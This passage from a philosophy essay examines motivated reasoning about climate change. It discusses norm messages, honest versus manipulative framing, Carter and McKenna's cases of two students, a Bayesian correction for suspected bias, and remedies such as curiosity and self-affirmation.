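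Neither argument implies that competing views about the cause of global warming are equally likely to be true. Hedden points out that direct evidence can favor one view over another, and there is plenty of it on the climate. Joshi's argument is a better reason to recheck that evidence than to ignore it.

### Norm messages and reframing

A Republican who learns that most Republicans accept that the climate is changing may find that agreeing is socially safer than she thought. That gives her a practical reason to agree, but little evidence that the climate is changing if most of them took their view from the same few sources.

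If the safety changes her mind, she may end up holding a true belief for a bad reason. Carter and McKenna describe a student, Tim, who has good evidence that humans are warming the planet but accepts it only because the people around him approve of it. In a family of sceptics, he would have rejected the same evidence. They compare him to a reader who dismisses evidence about a map from an Italian cartographer, then accepts identical evidence from a French one. They think Tim's belief is unjustified, although it is true and he has good evidence for it.

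The Republican could be better off than Tim. She may have already read good evidence about the climate but discounted it for fear of what her friends would think. If the poll removes that fear and she then weighs the evidence fairly, the poll has caused her to change her mind but isn't her reason for changing it. A survey that records only her new answer can't distinguish her from Tim.

Reframing raises a similar problem, along with the worry that it is manipulative. Nudges change how people see their options without changing the options. Levy defends them by arguing that most work as unspoken recommendations. For example, people tend to describe a research team by its success rate when they think well of it and by its failure rate when they don't, so a listener who responds to the wording is sensibly responding to the speaker's opinion. Levy adds that refusing to nudge isn't neutral if it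 leaves misleading cues in place.

This is a good defence of honest frames. A retired general who tells veterans that rising seas threaten military bases gives them a relevant fact and a sincere opinion. A campaigner who praises purity while privately finding the idea silly misleads the audience about why they should listen. Calling a compulsory charge an "offset" is also misleading if it makes people think they can refuse to pay. A reasonable test is whether the audience would still be persuaded if they knew why the campaigner had chosen those words.

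Even a sincere frame may not give people a reason for the particular belief it changes. Feinberg and Willer's purity text, for example, offered no evidence about global warming. Levy's account can justify readers' change in belief only if they took the text as a recommendation from someone whose judgment about the climate they had reason to trust.

### Suspecting the bias in oneself

Carter and McKenna's other student, Diane, believes in human-caused warming because she finds the evidence convincing, and other people's approval hardly affects her. Then she reads Kahan's research and learns that sophisticated people also slant evidence without noticing, and that people are poor judges of why they believe things. She can no longer rule out that she is like Tim. On some theories of knowledge, this doubt undermines her belief, even though she did nothing wrong in forming it.

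If that is right, the research casts doubt on nearly everyone's beliefs about politically contested facts. Carter and McKenna claim only that motivated reasoning raises this problem, and they admit that real people's reasons are more complicated than Tim's or Diane's. *In Defense of Bias* (2025) suggests one response by defending the idea that some knowledge is biased.

The evidence is also less worrying for Diane than she thinks. Most later studies did not find that numerate people are more biased, and people usually move towards evidence they dislike. She should correct for a limited bias, but the correction matters less when the evidence is strong. Suppose Diane started at 50% and judged that the evidence for human-caused warming had a likelihood ratio of 50, which took her to 98%. If she suspects that loyalty made her double the ratio, she should use 25, which still leaves her at 96%.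 But if she had given the evidence about a gun law a ratio of 2, the same correction would take her from 67% back to 50%. Suspecting herself of bias should therefore reduce her confidence only a little about the climate, but a lot on questions where the evidence is weak.

Such a correction won't help if she has seen only one side's studies. Joshi recommends looking for the best evidence on the other side as well as becoming less confident, but warns against switching sides on four or five issues just to look balanced, which would be no better than reading tea leaves. A comment on the online essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* passes on the useful advice to keep the impression one gets from evidence one has checked separate from the belief one holds after hearing other people's views. If friends share only their final beliefs, they can easily count the same opinion several times.

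Carter and McKenna mention expertise and payment for correct answers as possible protections against bias. They cite some evidence that experts are not subject to motivated reasoning when they judge questions in their own field. Neither protection is much use to most people reading about the climate, who are not climate experts and are not paid for correct answers.

Curiosity could help, because someone who enjoys surprises has a reason to read an article that contradicts her side. In *Confessions of a Motivated Reasoner*, the philosopher Josh May suggests that a thirst for knowledge can partly offset the worst motivated reasoning, though this is an opinion, not an experimental result. Actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to look for and act on evidence against one's own view, may also help. Pennycook and colleagues included it in their score for cognitive sophistication, and higher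 scores were not associated with greater polarisation over climate arguments, but other parts of the score may explain this.

In self-affirmation exercises, people write about something they value, such as a friendship, before they read unwelcome evidence. This is meant to make them feel secure, so that they have less need to defend their group's position. Like the prompt about past loyalty, the exercise does not change prior beliefs, so a reliable effect would be good evidence for Kahan's theory. However, attempts to replicate the benefits have had mixed results, so self-affirmation is not a dependable remedy.
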